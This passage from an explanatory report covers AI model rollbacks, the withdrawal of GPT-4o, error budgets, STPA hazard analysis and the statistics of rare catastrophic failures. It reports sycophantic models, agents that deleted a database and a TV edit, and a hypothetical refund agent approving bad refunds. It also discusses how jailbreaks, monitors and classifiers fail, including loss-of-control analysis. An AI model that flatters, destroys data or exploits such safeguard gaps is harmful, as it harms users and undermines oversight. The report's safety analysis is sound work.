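Finding chips to run the old version is harder. A large model may fill the memory of its accelerators (specialised AI chips), leaving no room for a second version. Once a rollout is complete, there may be no machines with the old version loaded. If the service can spare 5% of its machines at a time, engineers have to roll back in 20 rounds. In each round, they stop sending requests to one group of machines, let current requests finish, load the old weights, test them and return the machines to service. If each round takes an hour, mostly spent watching for errors, the rollback takes 20 hours.

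A developer can avoid most of this by keeping the old version running on spare machines for a few days after a launch, but idle accelerators are expensive. A slow rollout is cheaper. If engineers find the fault when only 5% of traffic has moved to the new version, most machines are still running the old one, so the engineers can redirect everyone to it almost at once.

The servers also have to refill their caches of processed conversations, because one set of weights can't use what another produced. ChangeRadar's *OpenAI* lists August 2026 prices for GPT-5.5 of $5.00 per million tokens of fresh input and $0.50 per million tokens of cached input. If those prices reflect the computation involved and 90% of a service's input normally comes from the cache, processing the same input with empty caches would take about five times as much computation. Moving all users at once could therefore overload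 the servers.

Ordinary chats are easy to move to the older model because the software usually sends the whole conversation with every message, and any model can read it. Agents are harder to move. A faulty agent may keep doing damage for hours if engineers let it finish its task, but stopping it may leave the job half done.

Engineers also have to restore the prompt, harness settings and classifier thresholds used with the old weights. If the new harness has to stay, they face Hilton's database problem, and his remedy of an intermediate release also works here. Before launching the new model, they can test the old one with the new harness, so that they have a tested combination to roll back to.

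A rollback also brings back the old version's faults. The GPT-4o version that OpenAI restored in April 2025 was itself sycophantic. If an update had made a model harder to jailbreak, rolling it back would make the model easier to jailbreak again.

### Quicker measures

Because a rollback takes hours, developers often try a faster fix first. They can edit the prompt when an instruction can restrain the fault, such as flattery. They can add a safety classifier or make an existing one stricter when the harm is narrow and a program can recognise it in the text, such as instructions for making a weapon. If engineers can't say what is wrong with a model, or it might ignore instructions, it is safer to switch to a weaker model that is already running. Anthropic has used an older model as a fallback for Fable 5.

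*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) also proposes limits on particular users, the number of requests, features and high-stakes uses. In one of its hypothetical incidents, a company raises its hourly prompt limit, and people begin running agents that destabilise a small country's government and steal trade secrets. The company restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved customers, such as emergency services, and contacts other safety-critical customers to discuss fallback systems. The paper recommends that developers agree on fallbacks with their customers before an incident, since customers can come to depend on a new model's abilities soon after launch.

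### Histories and memories

When a restored model continues a conversation that the faulty version began, it reads what the faulty version wrote. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) found that when one model continued another's conversation, its writing moved towards the earlier model's style. The effect was almost as strong six turns later. Paraphrasing the earlier turns removed much of the effect, so the new model was mostly picking up style rather than content.

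Agents can pick up working habits in the same way. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave agents linked shopping, travel and web search tasks and changed the model partway through. When a large Qwen model took over from a small one in the shopping tasks, it mentioned checking its work about as rarely as the small one did. Stronger models generally did worse with a weaker model's history than with their own, even when both histories had the same successes and failures, so earlier mistakes can't fully explain the difference.

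Summarising the small model's history helped the large Qwen model, which completed 29.9% of its remaining tasks with a summary and 23.7% with the full history. It still scored lower than it did with its own history. A developer could therefore summarise conversations from the faulty period before the restored model continues them. But a summary can do harm when an emergency forces a switch to a weaker model. The small Qwen model completed 28.6% of its tasks with the large model's full history and only 14.7% with a summary. If the developer withdrew the stronger model for a reason unrelated to the quality of its work, the weaker one should probably get the full history.

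These effects may be smaller between two versions of one model. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested nine models by having each answer the last turn of conversations that the others had begun. On questions about a passage of text, some models followed the earlier model's answers instead of rechecking the passage, but switching between GPT-5 variants made almost no difference. This is encouraging for routine rollbacks, though less so for rolling back a faulty update, because the fault is itself a difference between the two versions.

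ChatGPT can save notes about a user and use them in later chats, so these notes can remain after a rollback. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. If a flattering model saves a note that someone's business plan is brilliant, the restored model may read that note for months. A developer can find such notes if each one records which model version wrote it. Deleting every note from the faulty period would be simpler, but it would also delete useful information, such as a user's allergy.

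### A faulty agent that runs for six hours

A rollback can't reverse what an agent has already done. In April 2026 an AI agent wiped a company's database in nine seconds (Mallett, 2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*). Another agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a television season weeks before its release (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*). A model update didn't cause the database loss, and switching to different weights wouldn't have recovered the database or the edit, which could only be restored from a backup.

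A hypothetical agent handles 1,000 refund requests an hour for online shops. At 9 a.m. its developer releases an update to everyone. The new version misreads the shops' return deadlines and wrongly approves 3% of requests. Engineers discover this at 3 p.m., after the agent has handled 6,000 requests and approved 180 refunds it should have refused. At an average of $40 each, these come to $7,200.

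If the engineers only roll back the model, and traffic moves back at a steady rate over four hours, the agent will approve about 60 more bad refunds. They should first turn off the refund tool with a feature flag, which takes seconds, and queue new requests. Then they can restore the old weights without hurrying.

After the rollback, the company still has to deal with the 180 refunds. It may be able to cancel payments that haven't left its bank, but it can't unsend the confirmation emails, and it may decide to honour what they promised. Suppose the agent also wrote in each customer's record that the customer qualifies for late returns. The restored agent will read this and may approve more bad refunds, even with the old weights. Suppose also that one shop noticed the generous refunds at noon and told the agent to be stricter. The old version already applied the deadline correctly, so with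 that instruction it may refuse valid requests. Somebody has to correct the records and warn the shops.

Reading all 6,000 cases at a minute each would take 100 hours. A program could find the 180 bad refunds much faster by comparing dates, if the logs include the version that handled each case, its actions and the records it changed. A subtler fault, such as treating some customers less politely, would need human readers. If the developer had first released the update to 1% of traffic, the agent would have approved about two bad refunds in six hours, which might have been too few for anyone to notice.

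### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). People complained on Reddit, X and elsewhere that the new model was colder and less creative. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* noted that some users had lost a working routine.

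*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from nine days in August that used the hashtag #keep4o. About 13% described dependence on GPT-4o for work or similar tasks, and 27% described an emotional attachment. One user felt that their companion, Rui, could not exist on any other model. Another ran a creative business with GPT-4o as a partner and had received no warning of its removal. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were almost twice as likely as others to demand rights or a say in the decision (27.7% against 14.9%), but not clearly more likely to express grief. This suggests that keeping GPT-4o available would have prevented some of the anger, though perhaps not the attachment.

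OpenAI gave in within days, first letting paying users turn GPT-4o back on and then putting it in their model menu by default. Sam Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. Roytburg (2025) reported in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* that Altman also admitted OpenAI had botched the launch. OpenAI could act this quickly partly because it had kept a version of GPT-4o running for business customers.

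Users who chose the restored GPT-4o sometimes got answers from a different model. In late September, Nick Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models mid-conversation when the subject was sensitive or emotional, regardless of the user's choice. OpenAI meant this as a safety measure, but some users saw it as another withdrawal of GPT-4o.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. It said newer models now offered the warmth and creative help users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Based on the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had in April 2025, 0.1% would be 500,000 people. According to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), petitioners objected that the figure was artificially low because ChatGPT kept switching people to GPT-5 and free users couldn't choose GPT-4o at all. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026)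 reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users began building their own substitutes.

This time OpenAI kept to its decision. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that business customers could use GPT-4o inside custom chatbots until April 3, while everyone's old conversations switched to newer models. More than 30 people held a vigil outside the company's headquarters on February 28. By October, a petition to keep the model had 23,930 signatures.

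Withdrawing a model can hurt some of its users. The posts don't show how many, because they come from people who chose to protest in public. Lai's sample had only 381 authors, and Wu's 61,846 posts, collected over eight months, came from 6,270 accounts. Nobody measured the posters' health before and after the removal. Keeping a model in service can also do harm, and families had sued OpenAI over GPT-4o's conversations with vulnerable users. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays one researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety concern.

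So a developer has a good reason to reverse a bad change early, before people come to rely on it in their work or personal lives. Later, if the fault isn't urgent, the developer can reduce the harm of a rollback by giving notice and keeping both models available for a while. Lai also suggests archives, and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. The developer may have to withdraw a dangerous model immediately, and should then expect to help the people who relied on it.

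### Copies that nobody can recall

OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o because the weights never left its control. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. If the developer finds a serious fault, it can take down its own copy and publish a corrected version, and hosting companies may agree to switch to it. But the developer can't delete the copies on other people's machines, make their owners install the correction, or see what they do with the old version. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their framework because its restrictions are "largely unenforceable" for such models. They advise frontier developers to keep control over access and to be careful about partners who hold the weights.

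The Keep4o campaigners want open weights for the same reason, since no company could then take the model away. In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to release the March 2025 version, 量子位 reports. The coalition argued that OpenAI had rated GPT-4o as low risk for cyberattacks, biological threats and autonomy. But those ratings date from August 2024 and don't cover flattery. The March 2025 version is probably the sycophantic one that OpenAI restored after its April rollback, and nobody could roll it back once OpenAI had released the weights.

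The coalition also asked OpenAI to at least promise not to delete the weights. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Stored weights let a developer bring a model back or study it later without keeping it publicly available in the meantime.

### Dated versions

Dated versions, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, are meant to protect businesses from unannounced changes to a hosted model's weights. Customers can choose when to move to another version. The alternative is a name that always points to the newest model, such as OpenAI's "chat-latest". OpenAI regularly changes the model behind that name, most recently on November 24, 2026, and recommends its GPT-6.2 models for commercial products instead, according to its *Changelog*. Using a dated version doesn't keep the servers or the safety classifiers the same,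 so faults like Anthropic's in August 2025 can still affect the answers.

Some models never get a fixed, dated version. OpenAI said in March 2025 that it planned one for the GPT-4o then in ChatGPT, but Wu found that the last dated version was still from November 2024. Customers who preferred the later model had to use a name whose underlying model could change, and OpenAI shut that name down four days after GPT-4o left ChatGPT.

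Dated versions also expire. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. Preview models may get only two weeks. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the last dated text versions of GPT-4o on January 14, 2027, only three months later. It gave no reason for the short notice in its list of retirements. Versions that customers have fine-tuned (trained further on their own examples) shut down with the model they came from, though some customers may be able to pay for dedicated machines to keep theirs running.

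In a 2026 *Deprecation notice* to customers, OpenAI cited reliability and simpler model selection as reasons to close old versions. Security is another reason, because attackers can pick the weakest version available. Suppose a new jailbreak has a 10% chance of working on any one version. If the chances were independent, it would work on at least one of five versions 41% of the time. Related models share many weaknesses, so the real figure would probably be lower, but the developer still has to test every new safeguard on all five. The danger also depends on what the old model can do. A jailbroken GPT-4o is less useful to an attacker than a jailbroken model from last month, but last month's model is the one engineers are most likely to need for a rollback. They can keep it loaded on a few of their own machines without offering it to customers.

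## What can an error budget mean for harms that must never happen?

A chatbot service that handles 100 million messages a day produces a billion responses in ten days, and a 99.9% target allows a million of them to fail. Most users will put up with these failures if they are clumsy or slightly wrong answers, but allowing even a hundred is absurd if each one gives real help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

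A developer could set a separate target that counts only requests for such help. Suppose one message in a million asks for it, or 100 a day, and the safeguards stop 99.9% of them. One would still get through every ten days, or about 36 a year. Across all traffic, that is a success rate of 99.9999999%, and the failure rate is ten thousand times lower than the 0.001% Treynor Sloss thinks no user would notice. Most people who got an answer would never build anything, so there would be far fewer than 36 catastrophes a year, but the developer doesn't know how many.

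Even with more nines, an error budget has a deeper problem because it treats failures as interchangeable. Google acknowledges that a failed sign-up matters more than a failed check for new email, but finds that counting them equally is often a reasonable approximation. It isn't reasonable when one failure can kill more people than all the others inconvenience. Under Thurgood's policy, a service that has exceeded its error budget may resume releases once its four-week record is back within the objective, which makes sense after an outage but not after a failure that killed people.

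### A budget that people are meant to spend

In Google's book on SRE, Treynor Sloss writes that a team would ideally spend its whole error budget on the risks of launching quickly. Google treats an availability target as a maximum as well as a minimum. A team with plenty of budget left can take more risks, and a team that still finds launches too slow may loosen the target.

Google causes some outages on purpose. *SLOs, SLIs, SLAs, oh my* (Ross and Rensin, 2017) describes a set of test servers that were so reliable that other teams began running important services on them, although the servers' owners had promised only to respond within one business day. Google now blocks most traffic to these servers for several hours every quarter so that nobody relies on them more than they should.

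Spending an error budget makes sense for outages, where the harm is small and reversible and the company gains something by accepting it. Applied to catastrophic harm, the same reasoning would let a team cut back on testing because it had gone a quarter without contributing to a mass killing. The team would also learn very little from a clean quarter, since a service with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year has about a 90% chance of going ten years without one.

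### Google's budgets of zero

Treynor Sloss, who founded SRE at Google, reached a similar conclusion about some of the company's products. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) says that error budgets worked well for products that were mostly simple web services, which kept little information between requests. Google's products can now leak private data, lose it or break regulations. Falzone and Treynor Sloss want to prevent such failures altogether, and write of "error budgets of zero" for them. Jeffrey Snover, an engineer who joined Google partly to work on risk management, recalls in Google's *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* that Treynor Sloss asked him how to balance reliability and innovation "without the loss".

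Falzone and Treynor Sloss wrote about losses that a company can survive and sometimes compensate people for, but their argument applies more strongly to mass casualties.

However, a budget of zero, which corresponds to an objective of 100%, can't work like an ordinary error budget. Until the first loss, the service meets its objective and the budget gives the team no reason to slow down. The budget requires the team to stop only after the first loss, which is too late. Engineers need some other way to decide what to change before anything goes wrong.

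Google's answer is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards by examining how a system's controls could fail to enforce its safety constraints. Google's engineers have used STPA on some of the company's most complex systems, although Google still says it is "exploring" the theory behind it.

### STPA and the 2021 quota incident

The theory comes from Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She treats an accident as a loss of control, which can happen even when every part works. Engineers usually explain an accident as a chain of failures and look for the part that broke. Theo Klein, an engineer on Google Maps, illustrates Leveson's point with a butter knife and an electrical socket. Both are reliable, but a curious person can still use them to electrocute himself.

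Falzone and Treynor Sloss explain STPA through a 2021 outage at Google. Google limits the computing resources that some of its internal services may use. A program called the quota rightsizer monitors each service and lowers its limit if the service consistently uses less than that. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the analysis of such a system into four steps.

Analysts begin with the losses somebody considers unacceptable, such as an outage of a service that much of Google depends on. They then list hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. In a nuclear plant, a release of radioactive material is a hazard. Whether it kills anyone may depend on the wind, which engineers can't control, so they concentrate on the release. At Google, the hazard was a critical service whose resource limit was below what it needed.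 The safety constraint is the opposite of the hazard, so every critical service must have the resources it needs.

The second step is to diagram who or what controls what. The rightsizer sends commands to the quota system and receives information about each service's resource use. To control anything, the rightsizer needs a goal, a way to act, a model of the system and a way to observe it.

In the third step, analysts ask how each command could be unsafe. The controller might not give a needed command, might give a wrong one, might give one at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or might stop one too soon or continue it too long. For example, lowering a service's limit below what the service needs is a wrong command.

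The last step is to work out what could cause the unsafe command or prevent a safe one from working. The rightsizer might miscalculate, or it might receive false information. Its command might never arrive, or the quota system might carry it out wrongly. Engineers had focused mostly on the rightsizer's calculations. They understood less about how it got data on each service's usage, a process that involved several data collectors and complicated arithmetic.

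In 2021 the rightsizer received a usage figure far below what a critical service was using, and it calculated a new limit to match, as its designers intended. The system held the reduction for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it sent no alert that the change was pending. It then applied the reduction, which caused a major outage.

For those weeks, Google's system was in a hazardous state without causing any harm. No requests were failing, so an error budget based on failed requests would have stayed untouched. An alarm for any critical service about to receive less than it was using would have given engineers weeks to act, provided it took its figures from a different source. Falzone and Treynor Sloss found many ways to improve the information reaching the rightsizer, none of which involved changing its objective.

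### An STPA of a model release

Suppose a developer is about to release a more capable model with a safety classifier that blocks help with biological weapons. The loss is that many people die from a weapon the model helped someone make. The hazard is that people the developer hasn't vetted can get substantial help with such a weapon. The developer can't control whether any of them uses that help, just as a nuclear plant's operator can't control the wind.

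Leveson and Thomas recommend a second kind of constraint for when prevention fails. For AI deployment, this means the developer must detect when dangerous help becomes available and cut off access before anyone can use it.

The control diagram would include a release manager who opens the model to more users, a safety team that can restrict access, and the classifier. They learn about the model from tests, automated monitors, outside testers and users. Restricting access could be unsafe in all four ways:

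| Unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | Testers report a working jailbreak, but nobody restricts access |
| Wrong | The team blocks the chat app but leaves business customers' access open |
| Wrong time | The team acts after a user has copied the instructions |
| Stopped too soon | The team restores access before the fix has reached every server |

The release manager's decisions need the same scrutiny. Suppose the manager widens the rollout because the classifier caught 99.9% of test attacks, but testers ran those attacks on the previous model. The new model explains dangerous procedures in a way that the classifier often doesn't recognise. Everyone has followed the process and the figure is correct for the old model, but, as with the rightsizer, the decision was based on the wrong information. A useful requirement would be that the servers block public access to any model until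 the classifier has passed its tests with that exact model.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent used inside an imaginary AI company based on public documents. One hazard they identify is that the safeguards don't match what the deployed model can do. They point out that a model upgrade can create this gap overnight, because staff have adjusted the monitors to the previous model.

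They also examined cases where the order to shut down an agent comes after the agent has done something dangerous. The warning may have been stuck in a queue, or the company may have taken too long to decide. Something similar happened at OpenAI in September 2026, when a training job kept running long after a monitor had raised the alarm.

Carlucci and colleagues found that the public documents name a role with authority to expand a deployment but none with authority to shrink it. Companies may have assigned that authority privately. Still, a diagram of who controls what makes such a gap easy to see, while an evaluation of the model would not reveal it.

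### How much can STPA promise?

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that AI developers' safety frameworks mention workshops and discussions with experts but describe no systematic way of finding hazards. Some frameworks do start from catastrophic outcomes, as STPA does. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that identifies such outcomes and then maps the paths that could lead to them. STPA would also map the people, programs and procedures that are supposed to block those paths.

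*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that researchers have found STPA too slow for rapid development and that developers often lack the expertise. Google's experience suggests that the time required is manageable. In its first trial, Mylius recounts, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Klein's team spent 27 working hours analyzing the design of a system that adds road closures to Google Maps. They found seven flaws before anyone had built it, including one that could have sent drivers into a parade.

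These results show that STPA can find serious flaws quickly, but they come from people at Google who promote the method, and they don't include a comparison with what the same engineers would have found in an ordinary design review of the same length.

If a harm must never happen, a developer needs more than a quick way to find serious flaws. Klein says Google usually performs about 20% of an STPA because it has found so much by then. Snover contrasts this with the MIT approach, designed for things like nuclear plants, in which engineers have to deal with every problem they find. Google ranks scenarios by how many ways each can occur and how much it costs to prevent. That is a sensible way to improve a map, but if a model could help with a biological weapon, the unexamined 80% of the analysis may contain the scenario in which it does.

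Even a complete analysis offers no guarantee. Leveson and Thomas consider their four types of unsafe action provably complete, but analysts can still overlook an example of a type or leave someone out of the diagram. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts would probably produce different lists of hazards.

STPA also gives no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas call it a worst-case method, and Mylius argues that expert judgement may be the best tool available when data are scarce and the possible harm is severe. Carlucci and colleagues didn't try to quantify the risk of loss of control because there is no established way to break such an event into steps, no catastrophe of this kind has happened, and tests of whether a model tends to misbehave are still immature. A developer can therefore use STPA to find what to fix, but not to determine when the remaining risk is low enough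 to launch.

### Budgets for some faults and fixed rules for others

A developer can keep error budgets for ordinary faults and add fixed rules for catastrophic ones. Google, for example, advises taking down a contacts app that shows people each other's private contacts, regardless of how much error budget the app has left. An AI developer could use a budget to decide how often to adjust a model's tone, but forbid any launch without a tested classifier, however much budget remains.

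This arrangement is good, but it depends on sorting the faults beforehand. OpenAI's testers saw the flattery in GPT-4o mainly as a matter of tone. Some ChatGPT users later died after mental health crises. Nobody knows how much flattery contributed, but it plainly belonged in a stricter category than an awkward greeting. The developer should sort faults by the worst harm they could plausibly cause, and move a fault to the stricter category when new evidence warrants it.

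A fixed rule also has to describe something the developer can enforce. A developer can enforce "Never serve a model without a classifier tested on it" by having the server check for a record of the test. Even a developer who follows that rule perfectly can't enforce "Never help anyone make a weapon", because whether an answer helps depends on what the reader already knows, and any classifier will sometimes misjudge that.

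Ordinary error budgets can also give teams a reason to weaken safeguards. If a classifier wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless messages, a service handling 100 million a day will refuse about 100,000 of them. These refusals count against an ordinary budget, and a team that has exceeded it can reduce them most easily by making the classifier less strict. The developer therefore needs a rule against weakening a safeguard to meet an ordinary budget.

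Even with that rule, someone has to choose how strict the classifier is. If the developer delays a launch until the classifier misses only one attack in 1,000, but won't wait until it misses only one in 10,000, the developer has accepted a miss rate of one in 1,000, even if nobody has written that number down.

### The number behind "never"

Regulators in other dangerous industries publish such numbers. American and European guidance for large aircraft requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", meaning a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. At that rate, a country with 100 reactors would average one such accident per century.

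So "never" in these industries means "very rarely", and a developer that claims a budget of zero may be hiding a risk it should disclose. But neither number works like an error budget. Engineers use both to judge designs, and a year without a crash doesn't entitle an airline to skip maintenance. The aviation rules also combine their number with a fixed rule that forbids any design in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

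AI has no equivalent. California and New York define catastrophic risk partly by the size of the harm, with thresholds like the 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in OpenAI's framework, but give no figure for how likely such harm may be. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), 16 AI developers promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that most such thresholds are based on what a model can do, as a proxy for the likelihood and severity of harm.

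Many developers also judge only the risk that a new model adds to some baseline, and they choose different baselines. If a developer compares each model with the ones already available, total risk can grow even though no single release looks dangerous. Ten releases that each raise the risk by 10% would together multiply it by about 2.6.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to put the developers' thresholds on a common scale. For each type of attack, they calculate

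expected harm = *N* × *P* × *h*

where *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* is the probability that an attempt succeeds and *h* is the average harm from a success. The harm due to AI is the difference between this total with AI and without it. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, and assumed how much a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would increase the number and success of attacks. With public access to the model, the extra harm came to $67.9 billion a year.

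To keep annual harm below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to 1 / 67.9, or about 1.5%, of what public access gives them. Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves and present the result as an illustration. The original $500 billion could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and their total leaves out any benefit from AI-assisted defence. They also compare a year's harm from many small attacks with a legal definition that concerns a single incident. Their broader conclusion, that harm under unrestricted public access exceeds the benchmark, holds across the whole range, but the 1.5% figure is far too uncertain to use as a limit.

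For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose any number.

Their actual proposal for cyberattacks uses a capability test instead of the money calculation. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network using at most 100 million tokens. No model had done this before 2026. That April, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10 in the more recent of two evaluations.

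An outside tester could check this threshold, which is a great advantage, but ten attempts are too few. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would fail all ten about 35% of the time. Anterola and colleagues try to guard against a single lucky success by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. With the type of interval they chose, one success always puts it there, so the requirement changes nothing. Success also becomes more likely as the token limit rises, and attackers can set their own limit.

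For now, developers choose their own thresholds and can rewrite them. Anthropic's policy set one for significant help with new chemical and biological weapons. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that "many models already" gave such help if the threshold was read literally, but that this reading didn't match the risk it was worried about and it would probably revise the wording. Anthropic may well be right about the wording, but people who never use the model would bear much of the harm from a loosened threshold, whereas an SRE team that loosens an objective risks only its own service. Those people have a better claim than a product manager to a say in setting the threshold, and a regulator could represent them. Anterola and colleagues found no regulator with the power to enforce a common threshold. California can penalise developers only for breaking their own frameworks.

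### Counting near misses

A developer that can't measure the probability of a catastrophe can still measure how well its safeguards work. It could set objectives for the share of test attacks that get through, how long a model may run with a broken classifier, and how quickly someone must act on an alert. Carlucci and colleagues suggest similar measures, including the number and age of exceptions to security rules. They propose publishing summaries and giving the details to an auditor, because the full data could help an attacker.

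Developers can set these objectives without agreeing on how many deaths are tolerable. They could also use the figures to spot danger while there is still time to act, as Google could have done in 2021 by counting the critical services with pending cuts.

Exceeding such a budget should stop releases, but staying within it should not permit more risk. This removes the incentive to use up whatever is left.

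The count also has to be difficult to manipulate. Monitoring software counts failed web requests automatically, but a near miss is often recorded only if somebody reports it. If reports can stop a launch, people may stop making them. A count can also rise for harmless reasons. If a developer starts paying outsiders to find jailbreaks, reports may double even though the model is no less safe. Planted attacks avoid both problems. When testers send 1,000 dangerous requests through the live service and 3 succeed, the developer knows both how many attempts were made and how many it missed.

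It is harder to say whether a low rate of near misses means a low risk of catastrophe. Suppose a dangerous request has to get past the model's refusal, a classifier and a monitor that suspends accounts, and each misses 1% of attacks. If their failures are independent, all three will miss 0.01³, or one attack in a million. But if one attack in 1,000 uses a technique that defeats all three, the true rate is about a thousand times higher. The separate miss rates would hardly change, so a team that monitored only those would not notice the problem.

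Safeguards in the same company are unlikely to be fully independent. Carlucci and colleagues describe how they could weaken together over months. The same pressure to move faster leads staff to grant more exceptions, remove monitoring rules that never seem to catch anything, and review more work in the same time. Each change is reasonable by itself, but together they remove safeguards that were supposed to back each other up.

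Developers should therefore also count how often planted attacks defeat every safeguard at once, using attackers about as skilled as the people they fear. Of these measures, this count is the closest to the catastrophe itself, so it gives the best early warning, but it is also the most likely to be zero. If 10,000 planted attacks all fail, the developer learns that such breaches are uncommon, but it may need to rule out a rate far too low for 10,000 attacks to detect.

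## How much live use would show that a catastrophic failure is rare enough?

If 10,000 planted attacks all fail, the developer can at least put an upper limit on the share that would succeed. Suppose each attack has the same probability *p* of getting through, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which shrinks as *p* grows. By the usual convention, statisticians rule out any *p* that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time, so the limit is the value at which

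(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, or about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if 10,000 attacks all fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a service that receives 100 requests a day for help with a weapon could still see about 11 successes a year.

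The same rule applies to ordinary traffic. Suppose a canary handles ten million conversations without a catastrophic failure. The true rate could still be as high as 3 in ten million, so we couldn't tell from the canary alone whether a service with a billion conversations a day would have 300 failures a day or none.

If a whole service runs for some period without a catastrophic failure, the 95% confidence limit still allows for an average of up to three failures in a period of the same length. To show with 95% confidence that such failures average less than one a year, a developer would need three years without one at full traffic, or 300 years on a canary release that gets 1% of traffic. More users would not shorten this time, because they add opportunities for failure as fast as they add evidence.

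Developers often report zero failures without giving an upper limit on the true rate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) notes that "zero is not a rate" and gives the example of a study that found no misgrading in 2,800 runs of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 930. The rule also assumes that every failure is detected. If a grader catches only half of them, the limit doubles.

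### A million years of testing

Engineers met this problem when computers began to fly aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA took a typical requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. At a constant failure rate, such a system runs for an average of ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before it fails. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years, and they thought that few projects could afford more than ten copies. A single failure would also give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

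They assumed that every input has the same small chance of causing a failure, and noted that testing would take even longer if that chance varied over time. The one exception they found was a system that receives only one input a day. If engineers can test an input for it in a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed would not shorten the wait.

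Fixing bugs along the way doesn't save enough time. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed its first six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft requirement, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which describe how evidence should change an observer's beliefs. They also assumed a constant failure rate, and tests that represent real use. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and then sees it run for a time *t*₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time *t* is

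*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

The program therefore has a 50% chance of running as long again without a failure, and a 9% chance of running another ten times as long. The observer has to see a billion hours without a failure to have even odds of a billion more.

An observer who already had good reason to trust the program would need less testing, but such reasons are hard to find. Suppose a company has used the same development method for ten products, and all ten proved extremely reliable. After *n* such successes, Littlewood and Strigini's formula puts the chance that the next product will be as reliable at (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2), which here is 11/12. That leaves about an 8% chance of falling short, which is far too high when the requirement is one in a billion. They found that combining a good track record with a long clean test gives only modestly more confidence than either alone.

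Some complex software has proved extremely reliable. Telephone switches in the American Bell system reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But engineers learned this only by running many switches for years, and an AI developer has no such record when it decides whether to release a model.

Regulators knew about the difficulty. The aviation requirement of one catastrophic failure per billion hours excluded software faults because nobody had a trustworthy way to estimate their probability. Certification relied on good practice and documentation instead. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes a similar position in a later industrial standard, IEC 61508, and quotes it as recommending statistical tests while recognising that they can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

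### Attackers, new uses and new models

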